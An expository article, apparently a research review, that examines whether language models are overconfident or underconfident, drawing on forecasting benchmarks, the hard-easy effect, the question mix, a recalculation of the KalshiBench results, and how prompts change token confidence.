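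The average varies less than the individual forecasts unless they always move together, so the slope is usually above 1 and the average is too timid. In the example it is 0.09/0.0612, or 1.47. (This slope uses probabilities, unlike the calibration slope, which uses log-odds.)

Runs of the same model can draw on different information because they search for different things. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example in which five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Only one run identified the site's static map images as important, since someone would have to edit them by hand. Its forecast was 28%, while the average of all five was 57%. The site did not make the change in time.

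Human forecasts show the same effect. Alur and colleagues tried different multipliers on the superforecasters' medians, which combined about eight people's forecasts per question. The best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same as the √3 (about 1.73) they used for the AI. This doesn't mean that each superforecaster is underconfident, and the AIA result alone doesn't show that o3 is underconfident either.

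The more the ten AIA runs disagreed, the more of the AIA result averaging can explain. Averaging lowers the Brier score by the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. A single run scored 0.1182 and the ten-run average scored 0.1140, a difference of about 0.004, so a typical run was about 6 percentage points from the average. The difference in the two-forecaster example is 0.029, about seven times as large.

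A rough calculation suggests that such small disagreements can't account for the whole improvement. If the averages had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across questions (a variance of 0.09) and the individual runs were calibrated, the slope would be (0.09 + 0.004)/0.09, or about 1.05. Multiplying log-odds by √3 is a much stronger correction, which increases a forecast's distance from 50% by a factor of 1.7 near 50% and 1.3 at 85%.

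The AIA Forecaster's best multiplier was 2.27, which was also higher than the superforecasters'. If averaging were the only cause, ten runs of one model should probably need less correction than eight different people, who are likely to differ more in what they know. So some of o3's individual forecasts were probably underconfident too, although only a test on single runs could confirm this.

### The same correction on single forecasts

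Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran such a test on a different model, GPT-5.1. Their study is mainly about making related forecasts agree with each other, for example so that a candidate is never more likely to win by at least 5 points than by at least 1. As a comparison, they also extremized single forecasts by √3. The model could search the web, and the questions came from ForecastBench releases between May and July 2026. Prediction markets supplied 243 of the questions, and the other 1,344 were based on datasets such as economic statistics. The two groups counted equally.

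This time extremizing raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs instead lowered it to 0.1417. The failure of extremizing is more surprising because the prompt included a warning to GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If the warning had any effect, it should have made the forecasts less extreme and extremizing more useful.

The result is evidence against using √3 as a general correction, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. Multiplying by √3 would also worsen forecasts that were calibrated or slightly underconfident, though a smaller multiplier might have helped the underconfident ones.

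Random variation between runs may also have contributed. It makes some single forecasts too high and others too low, which pushes them towards overconfidence, and averaging removes much of it. GPT-5.1's runs typically fell about 10 points from their average and varied more than o3's. If averaging matters in this way, extremizing should help averages and harm single forecasts, as happened across the two studies. But the studies also used different models, search tools and questions, so the difference could have other causes. Extremizing GPT-5.1's ten-run average would help separate those causes from the effect of averaging.

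### Differences between question sources

ForecastBench combines sources with very different questions, and the right amount of confidence differs between them. Murphy calculated how often each type resolved "yes":

| Type of question | Share resolving "yes" |
|---|---|
| Will a measure of armed conflict spike tenfold? | about 0% |
| Will a swimming world record still stand? | 99% |
| Will a share price or similar market value be higher? | 58% |
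| Will an economic series from the FRED database be higher? | 42% |

A model might give every tenfold spike a 5% chance and every rise in a share price an 80% chance. It would be underconfident about the spikes, which almost never happen, and overconfident about the share prices, because only 58% of those questions resolve "yes". No single multiplier can correct both, because one above 1 would improve the spike forecasts but make the share-price forecasts worse. Whether the model looks underconfident or overconfident overall can therefore depend on how many questions come from each source.

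The AIA results also suggest that the best correction varies with the questions. The Brier score was 0.1140 without correction, 0.1071 when Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to other ForecastBench questions, and 0.1104 when they fitted it to an older set of forecasting questions. Fitting to the older set therefore gave only about half the improvement.

In April 2026, Murphy tried a version of Platt scaling that adds a separate constant for each source. He measured the results with the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. In preliminary tests on the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the version with separate constants added 0.98. When the model did not see the market's own forecast, the gains rose to 1.48 and 1.80 points. Murphy suggests that there is less to correct when the model sees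 the market's forecast.

The extra gain from the separate constants suggests that Kimi's errors differed between sources. It doesn't show which sources made the model look overconfident or underconfident, because a constant shifts forecasts towards "yes" or "no" without changing their spread in log-odds.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from either version. He also tested the opposite of extremizing, a method that pulls the average towards 50% when runs disagree. He used cross-validation, which tests settings on questions left out of the fitting, to choose the strength of the pull, and the best setting was zero. These results give little reason to apply a general correction to Gemini's averaged forecasts in either direction.

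### The effect of the prompt

Changing the prompt can change whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident, even when the questions and news stay the same. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Each model received summaries of relevant news articles and made five forecasts per question.

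With a prompt that asked directly for a probability, the models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Events that Qwen3-32B rated as almost certain happened only half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated as more likely than that happened much less often than it predicted.

The other prompt asked the model to write a fictional scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. Lu wanted to know whether fiction would draw out knowledge that a direct question did not. Instead, the prompt made both versions of Claude Sonnet she tested, 3.5 and 3.6, "extremely underconfident". They gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

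Their accuracy also fell. On the main set of 334 questions, the Brier score for the median of Claude 3.6 Sonnet's five forecasts rose from 0.181 to 0.235, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Averaging forecasts based on different information can't explain this underconfidence, because all five runs had the same news summaries.

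## The view that the verdict depends on the test

Some researchers think neither verdict describes AI systems in general, because the same model can look overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. The best-developed evidence is the *hard-easy effect*, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists first described it in people. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people answering two-choice questions were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more.

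### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues looked for the same effect in eleven language models, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They used six question sets. BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia, and SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions. SAT-EN tests reading comprehension with questions from a US college entrance exam, and LSAT-AR consists of logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer that the researchers supply, and about half of these answers are false. The researchers created the sixth set, LifeEval, themselves.

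The models stated their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions they gave one number per option, and the researchers took the option with the highest number as the model's answer. The researchers kept only the questions that all eleven models answered in a usable form (not "maybe", for example), which cut LSAT-AR from 230 questions to 86.

The headline result, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, combines large gaps in both directions. Averaging the paper's figures for each model gives the following picture (the gaps are in percentage points and rounded separately):

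| Question set | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap, all models | Gap, reasoning models | Gap, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 | +11 | +37 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 | +14 | +19 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 | +8 | +12 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 | −1 | +14 |
| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 | −13 | −12 |

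On both SciQ and SAT-EN, every model was underconfident except Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eleven on those sets.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, solved at least 95% of the LSAT-AR puzzles and were underconfident by an average of 2 points. The other seven solved 29% to 45% of the same puzzles and were overconfident by an average of 41 points. The strong models' average underconfidence came entirely from o3, which was underconfident by 15 points. The other three strong models were overconfident by 1 to 4 points.

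### Predicting lifespans

The five other sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. In one version, the model has to guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and estimate how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

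Michael and colleagues could calculate the exact chance that a guess was right from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of age $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$, given the person's sex and the age already reached, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models reached 53% to 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as possible, and any large gap had to come from their confidence.

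With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence, but the actual probability was only 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. As the task became easier, the models' confidence rose by only 46 points, while the actual probability rose by 82.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. In a regression of the signed gap on difficulty, a coefficient of 0 means that confidence follows difficulty fully, and 1 means that it doesn't respond. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1.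 The chat models also gave rounder numbers, usually multiples of 5%.

Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for values from the tables. It found strong evidence of such values in half or more of the responses from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These two models are better evidence that reasoning models adjust well. On the questions where the check found no sign of memorization, their coefficients were 0.18 and 0.26, still far below the chat models' average of 0.73.

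Better adjustment didn't remove the underconfidence on easy questions. On SciQ and SAT-EN, the reasoning models were slightly more underconfident than the chat models.

### How noise can produce both verdicts

One explanation of the hard-easy effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. In psychology, this argument is associated with *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994). Erev and colleagues wanted to reconcile two lines of research on people. Some researchers grouped judgments by stated probability, checked how often they were right, and usually found overconfidence. Others grouped judgments by objective probability, looked at what people had stated, and usually found underconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which random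 error distorts an accurate judgment before the person states it.

Suppose an AI model answers 1,000 hard questions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 1,000 easy ones, each with a 90% chance. It reports the correct chance except on a quarter of each group, where it reports 90% for a hard question or 60% for an easy one. Of the 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, 750 are to easy questions and 250 to hard ones, so 675 + 150 = 825 are right.

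| Answers grouped by | Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 60% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 82.5% | +7.5 points |
| True chance of being right | Hard (60%) | 67.5% | 60% | +7.5 points |
| True chance of being right | Easy (90%) | 82.5% | 90% | −7.5 points |

The model is overconfident on its most confident answers and underconfident on the easiest questions, though its confidence and accuracy over the whole test are both 75%. If the test had four hard questions for every easy one, the same model would be overconfident by 4.5 points, and it would be underconfident by the same amount if the proportions were reversed.

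The result for easy questions depends on the limits of the scale. In the example, the model can only report too little confidence on an easy question and too much on a hard one. If errors were equally likely in both directions at every level of difficulty, grouping by true chance would show no gap, but grouping by confidence still would. Real confidence scales end at 0% and 100%, so errors near either end mostly go toward the middle.

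Noise could also explain the two-group example. Suppose the system had a 60% chance of answering each hard question correctly and a 99% chance for each easy one. If it reported 99% for about 51 hard questions, 60% for about 128 easy ones, and the correct chance for the rest, its accuracy would be 70% where it reported 60% and 95% where it reported 99%, as in the example. Grouped by true chance, the same answers would show about 5 points of overconfidence on the hard questions and about 9 points of underconfidence on the easy ones, the reverse of the pattern by stated confidence.

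Independent evidence indicates that models have only a rough sense of difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard mathematics problems were by the share of other models that got them wrong. Difficulty had a correlation of about 0.55 with how often a model changed its answer when the problem was reworded, but only about 0.25 with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded.

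### How much of the effect is statistical

Chance can produce a hard-easy effect even when a model's reported confidence has no noise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question and always reports 70%. On one test of 20 questions it happens to get 16 right, so the test looks easy and the model looks underconfident by 10 points. On another it gets 12 right, so the test looks hard and the model looks overconfident by 10 points. The same luck affects both how easy the test looks and the gap between confidence and accuracy.

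Merkle, in *The Disutility of the Hard-Easy Effect in Choice Confidence*, worked out when the effect appears. If $d$ is the accuracy on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, the covariance between accuracy and the signed gap is

$$\text{Cov}(d,\,f-d) = \text{Cov}(d,f) - \text{Var}(d)$$

The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, always appears when accuracy varies more between tests than confidence does. Merkle showed that both perfectly calibrated judges and judges whose confidence is unrelated to the questions would produce the effect on almost any realistic set of tests. The effect alone therefore can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

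This objection is weaker against the results from Michael and colleagues. Most of their sets are large enough that luck would change a model's accuracy by only a point or two. Even on the 86 LSAT-AR puzzles, the standard error is about 5 points, far below the average gap of 25. In LifeEval, the researchers compared confidence with exact probabilities, so luck had no effect, and a perfectly calibrated model would have had no gap at any margin.

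The way researchers choose questions can affect how overconfident people appear. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed studies of people answering two-choice general-knowledge questions. For 35 of the results, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined domain, such as all German cities above a certain size. For the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 and 9 percentage points respectively. Difficulty explained only part of the difference. Among question sets with about 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still 5 points for random questions and 10 for the others.

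Juslin and colleagues also tried to remove the statistical effects from their own laboratory's data. Before correction, the signed gap fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for luck and for errors near the ends of the scale, it fell by only 2 points, which was too little to rule out chance. They warned that each correction rests on assumptions and that applying both could cause errors to build up.

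To control for luck, they used a method from *Overconfidence*, by Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). It uses half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, so that the same lucky guesses can't affect both. Using methods designed to separate real effects from statistical ones, Klayman and colleagues still found some overconfidence in people. It varied by subject, but "not as a function of difficulty". People showed little overconfidence on two-choice questions and a lot when they gave ranges. Epstein and colleagues likewise found some of the largest gaps in AI systems when they asked for ranges.

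Not all psychologists accepted the statistical explanation. Harvey (1997) noted that some overconfidence seemed to remain even when the questions were chosen fairly. He also objected that people who called overconfidence a regression effect were using the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

### What remains of the 9-point gap

The mix of questions has a large effect on the average that Michael and colleagues report. If every question counts equally, the per-model figures give 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published 88% and 79%, but the gap is the same 9 points. Other choices would have given different results:

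| Choice of questions | Signed gap |
|---|---|
| All six sets, each question counted equally | +9 points |
| All six sets, each set counted equally | +7 points |
| HaluEval left out, each question counted equally | +6 points |
| SciQ and SAT-EN only, each question counted equally | −6 points |

HaluEval could reasonably be left out, because its accuracy measures how many true answers the researchers supplied, not how well the models answered. The prompt also presents each answer as the model's own, which Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found raises confidence.

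SciQ and SAT-EN supplied 19% of the questions. If they had supplied about two-thirds, with the proportions within the easy and hard groups unchanged, the average gap would have been zero. Depending on the mix, the same per-set results could give any average from 12 points of underconfidence to 25 of overconfidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, in which a pooled average hides poor calibration on hard subjects because easy ones dominate. It recommends giving every subject equal weight. Equal weighting makes the average less dependent on the size of each set, but the average still depends on which subjects the researchers include.

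BoolQ provides some evidence of overconfidence that difficulty can't explain. The models got 82% of its two-choice questions right, and ten of the eleven were overconfident by 8 to 17 points. At that accuracy, Juslin and colleagues would expect the statistical effects to produce underconfidence. They regarded overconfidence above 75% accuracy as much stronger evidence of a real bias, and they found no study of people that showed it clearly with randomly drawn questions. But BoolQ isn't a random sample from a defined domain either.

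Errors in BoolQ's answer key could also account for much of the gap. Eight of the models scored between 83% and 86% on BoolQ, although their scores on LSAT-AR ranged from 35% to 97%, so something other than ability may be limiting their BoolQ scores. The models' average confidence on BoolQ was 92%. If one in ten of the listed answers were wrong, a model that was right 92% of the time would score 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 83.6%, and the errors would explain nearly all of the gap. The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption.

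The mix of questions can't explain differences between models that answered the same questions. On LifeEval, chat models were 14 points overconfident and reasoning models were 1 point underconfident. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B was 17 points overconfident and o3 was 3 points underconfident.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between models. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mini, answered questions from 38 standard and hard tasks, then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Their confidence was almost always too high. Larger models had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy on the standard tasks, but even they were poorly calibrated on the hard ones. The size of the gaps depends on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities.

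Michael and colleagues agree that noisy confidence and hard questions explain part of the overconfidence they found, but argue that "there is more to it than that". Their main additional explanation is that models are unaware that they lack relevant knowledge. They also suggest that training on human preferences may reward models for sounding sure.

Missing knowledge could explain confident mistakes on BoolQ or LSAT-AR, but it explains the LifeEval results less well, because most chat models made nearly the best possible guesses about lifespans and still overstated their chances of being right. Noise alone doesn't fully explain the overconfidence either, because random errors that cancel out would leave no average gap between confidence and accuracy. Either the chat models have a general bias towards high confidence, or their confidence is suited to easier questions than these. To tell the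 two apart, researchers would need to test the models on a representative sample of the questions people ask them.

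## What the confidence number refers to

Researchers can attach different confidence numbers to the same answers, so even a representative sample of questions wouldn't settle whether AI systems are overconfident. A figure of 90% can be the chance that an event happens or the chance that an answer is right. A token probability depends on the text before the answer, and for the same set of answers it can average 15% after one prompt and 73% after another. Either difference is large enough to make an underconfident system look overconfident.

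### Two ways to state one belief

A 5% probability that an event will happen and 95% confidence in the answer "no" express the same belief. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", confidence in "yes" is $p$ and confidence in "no" is $1-p$. A forecaster who always gives the more likely answer has confidence $\max(p, 1-p)$ in it, which is never below 50%.

Forecasting benchmarks usually use event probabilities. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), for example, defines a forecast as the probability that the outcome is "yes" and calculates the Brier score and the ECE from it. The choice of scale doesn't affect the Brier score, because switching from "yes" to "no" only reverses the sign of the difference between forecast and outcome, and squaring removes the sign.

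Whether the number is the probability of an event or confidence in an answer can change whether a forecaster looks overconfident or underconfident. Suppose events that she gives a 5% chance happen 15% of the time, and events that she gives a 95% chance happen 85% of the time. In a reliability diagram of event probabilities, she looks underconfident at 5% and overconfident at 95%. But in both cases she was 95% sure of an answer and was right 85% of the time, so she was overconfident by 10 points. For event probabilities, "overconfident" therefore has to mean further from 50% than the outcomes justify.

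In the two-group example, suppose all 1,000 questions have yes-or-no answers. In each group, the system answers "yes" to 200 questions and "no" to 300, and its accuracy is the same for both answers.

| Answer and confidence | Event probability | Questions | "Yes" outcomes | Event probability minus share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No", 99% | 1% | 300 | 15 (5%) | −4 points |
| "No", 60% | 40% | 300 | 90 (30%) | +10 points |
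| "Yes", 60% | 60% | 200 | 140 (70%) | −10 points |
| "Yes", 99% | 99% | 200 | 190 (95%) | +4 points |
| All | 44.1% (mean) | 1,000 | 435 (43.5%) | +0.6 points |

On average, the system's answers are still underconfident by 3 points, but its event probabilities are 0.6 points too high. The errors on "no" answers count with the opposite sign, so the average is 0.4 × (−3) − 0.6 × (−3) = +0.6. This figure measures a slight lean towards "yes", not how sure the system is of its answers. The ECE is 7 points on either scale.

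A researcher who confuses the two kinds of number can get a much larger error. Suppose the system reports its answer confidence, but the researcher scores it as the probability of "yes". Of the 500 questions with forecasts of 99%, only 205 (41%) resolved "yes", as did 230 (46%) of the 500 with forecasts of 60%. The system appears overconfident by 79.5 − 43.5 = 36 points, and its ECE is also 36 points, even though its answers are still slightly underconfident.

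### KalshiBench

This mistake seems to account for much of the overconfidence reported on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The ECE ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2-XHigh (GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning). Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

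The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes", which is an event probability. But the prompt also told the model that if it was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes answer confidence. A model that answered "no" and was 90% sure could reasonably have written either 10 or 90.

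GPT-5.2 evidently reported its confidence in the answer it chose, so it would write 90 for a "no" it was 90% sure of. It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave only one number below 50%, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a number of 50% or more. If these numbers were probabilities of the event, the model would have answered "no" at least 230 times while considering "yes" at least as likely.

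Nel's analysis still treated the confidence numbers as event probabilities. In its reliability table, the "Acc" (accuracy) column for GPT-5.2 averages 40.3% over all questions, or 121 out of 300, which is exactly how many questions resolved "yes". The model was actually right on 196 questions, or 65.3%. Its confidence averaged 79.8%, and 79.8 − 40.3 gives 39.5 points, the reported ECE. This ECE compares the model's confidence in its answers with how often events happened, so even a perfectly calibrated model could score badly.

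The published tables contain enough information to recalculate the gap for each model:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Reported ECE | Answer confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 12.0 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 28.4 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 29.8 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points |
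| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 39.5 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 29.7 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points |

Claude mostly gave the probability of the event, as the prompt asked. The other three models seem to have switched, from one question to the next, between that and the probability that their answer was right. In either case, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is the model's confidence in its answer, provided that it chose the side it considered more likely. A "no" with a 5 and a "no" with a 95 both become 95% confidence. The average confidences that Nel published match this calculation.

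All five gaps are still positive, so the recalculation doesn't make the models underconfident. But the gaps are much smaller than the reported errors, and GPT-5.2 no longer has the largest. With 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance. The other four gaps are too large to be explained that way.

The reliability table also greatly overstates how overconfident the models are in their most confident answers. When DeepSeek gave a number above 90%, its "accuracy" in that table was 31%, an apparent gap of 63 points. In a separate table in the same paper, which covers answers with an answer confidence above 90%, DeepSeek was wrong 14.7% of the time and the other models between 21% and 32%. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time, so the models are still overconfident at this level.

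Claude's results also show that overconfidence can look like underconfidence in the low bins. Claude gave 36 events a chance below 10%, with an average of 5.4%, and 19.4% of them happened. The reliability table lists this as a gap of −14 points, and a negative gap elsewhere means underconfidence. But Claude was overconfident that these events wouldn't happen, since it was about 95% sure and was right 81% of the time.

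The mistake affects the Brier scores too, because a 90% confidence in "no" that counts as a 90% chance of "yes" gets a large penalty whenever the answer is right. With answer confidence $c$ and mark $y$, the score is

$$\text{mean of } (c-y)^2 = \text{mean of } c^2 - 2 \times \text{mean of } cy + \text{accuracy}$$

The bins give an estimate of the first term, and the second follows from the published average confidence in all answers and in wrong answers. For GPT-5.2 the result is 0.663 − 1.069 + 0.653 = 0.247, compared with a published score of 0.433.

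| Model | Published Brier score | Recalculated (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.223 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.261 |

Claude's score hardly changes, as expected for a model that mostly followed the prompt. Nel found that only Claude did better than a forecaster who always gives the overall rate of "yes" outcomes and would score about 0.240. After the recalculation, DeepSeek also does better than that forecaster, as does Kimi by a small margin.

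### The claim that reasoning harms calibration

GPT-5.2's ECE of 39.5 points was Nel's main evidence that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. But GPT-5.2's gap is 14.8 points, about the same as Qwen3's. The three models that the paper describes as using extended reasoning or being "reasoning-enhanced" (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi) still have the three largest gaps. However, the test can't show what reasoning contributed, because the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.2 wasn't also tested with less reasoning.

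Comparisons between more similar models mostly favor reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Each model answered a question and placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six question sets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

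On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, for example, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time and had an ECE of 12.9 points. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, was right 72.7% of the time and had an ECE of 4.2 points. The 0.9-point gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop in ECE. Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off, but the paper's figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ. One set of figures may be a copying error.

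Researchers have also varied how much a single model reasons. In Goel, Chandak and colleagues' (2026) *FutureSim*, an agent reads news from early 2026 day by day, names possible outcomes for each question and assigns a probability to each outcome. Because every probability belongs to a named outcome, the confusion in KalshiBench can't arise. *FutureSim* uses a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. GPT-5.5's score rose with reasoning effort and then leveled off. With no reasoning, it scored far below zero, which is worse than making no predictions, although its accuracy suffered less. This suggests that reasoning helped the model choose its probabilities as well as its answers.

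Other results are less clear. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which asks models to predict ranges for future quantities, found that more reasoning generally improved calibration but hardly changed it for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning effort and log loss across the models it tested.

Some evidence points the other way, but it is narrower in scope. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that going from low to high reasoning raised the ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, but only on questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so more reasoning made the models more confident in these wrong answers. It may also have made them more confident in right answers, which would improve calibration on those questions.

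*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses "confidence" in a third sense. The researchers took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. Longer reasoning led Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess higher labels, which the researchers call overconfidence.

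But these guesses are about how sure the climate scientists were, not how sure the model was of its own guess. The model could choose "very high" while assigning that guess only a 40% chance of matching the label. The result shows that the model overestimates expert confidence, which could be true whether it is overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated in its own answers.

### The same answer after different prompts

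Token confidence is the probability that a model will write particular words after a particular text. This isn't the same as the probability that those words are a right answer, even though measuring it doesn't require the model to interpret a request for a number.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text matters. They tested five models with downloadable weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, which made 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model received a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed, and calculated the token confidence of the same answer in three contexts:

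1. After the question and the word "Answer:", both in the user's turn.
2. After the question in the user's turn and "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn.
3. After the original prompt, with the model's turn starting with "Guess:". This is the context in which the model had written the answer.

The token confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The first and third contexts gave very different results:

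| Average over 20 combinations | Question and "Answer:" | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 14.9% | 73.2% |
| Combinations with average confidence below accuracy | 18 | 0 |
| ECE | 30.9 points | 30.8 points |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The models look underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The answers and marks are the same in both columns, and the average ECE is nearly the same. A researcher who reported only the ECE would not see that the direction of the error had reversed.

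A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. A model can be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still give "Paris" a low probability as the first word of its reply, because it would normally start with "The capital". Kim and Kang found that an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised average token confidence from 18.5% to 56.2%. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's had little effect.

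The original prompt also has an advantage because it produced the answers. The models wrote the most probable token at each step, which favors answers that score highly in that context. To measure this, the researchers collected a second set of answers to the same questions, using the instruction to give only a short guess. The two sets had almost the same token confidence when scored after the bare question, but the first set scored 18.7 points higher on average when scored after the original prompt.

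A difference in scale alone would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the original prompt must also change which answers receive the highest confidence, and it separates right answers from wrong ones better. This makes the difference between the contexts hard to correct with a single formula.

Smaller changes to the prompt have much smaller effects. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten wordings of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On two question sets, the token-based confidence of equivalent answers varied between wordings with a standard deviation of only about 5 or 6 points. But all ten wordings asked for a concise answer, so the two studies are compatible if what matters is whether the prompt asks for a short answer.

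Kim and Kang found the same effect in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models and mostly small on multiple-choice questions, where even the simpler prompt asked for a single letter, so there was no reason for a response to start with anything else. In this format, ECE changed little for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it still changed by 15 points on one question set and 34 on the other. The main experiments covered only short answers without prior reasoning, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a model that reasons first.

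### Comparing stated and token confidence

One reason studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated could be the context in which they measure token probability. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing from the bare question to the original prompt reversed which of the two had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. In all eight, the difference in ECE was too large to be chance in both contexts.

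Accuracy largely determines which context makes token confidence look better calibrated. An average token confidence of 73% is likely to be closer than 15% to a model's accuracy when the model is right most of the time, while 15% is likely to be closer when it is usually wrong. Token confidence was better calibrated with the original prompt in 8 out of 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

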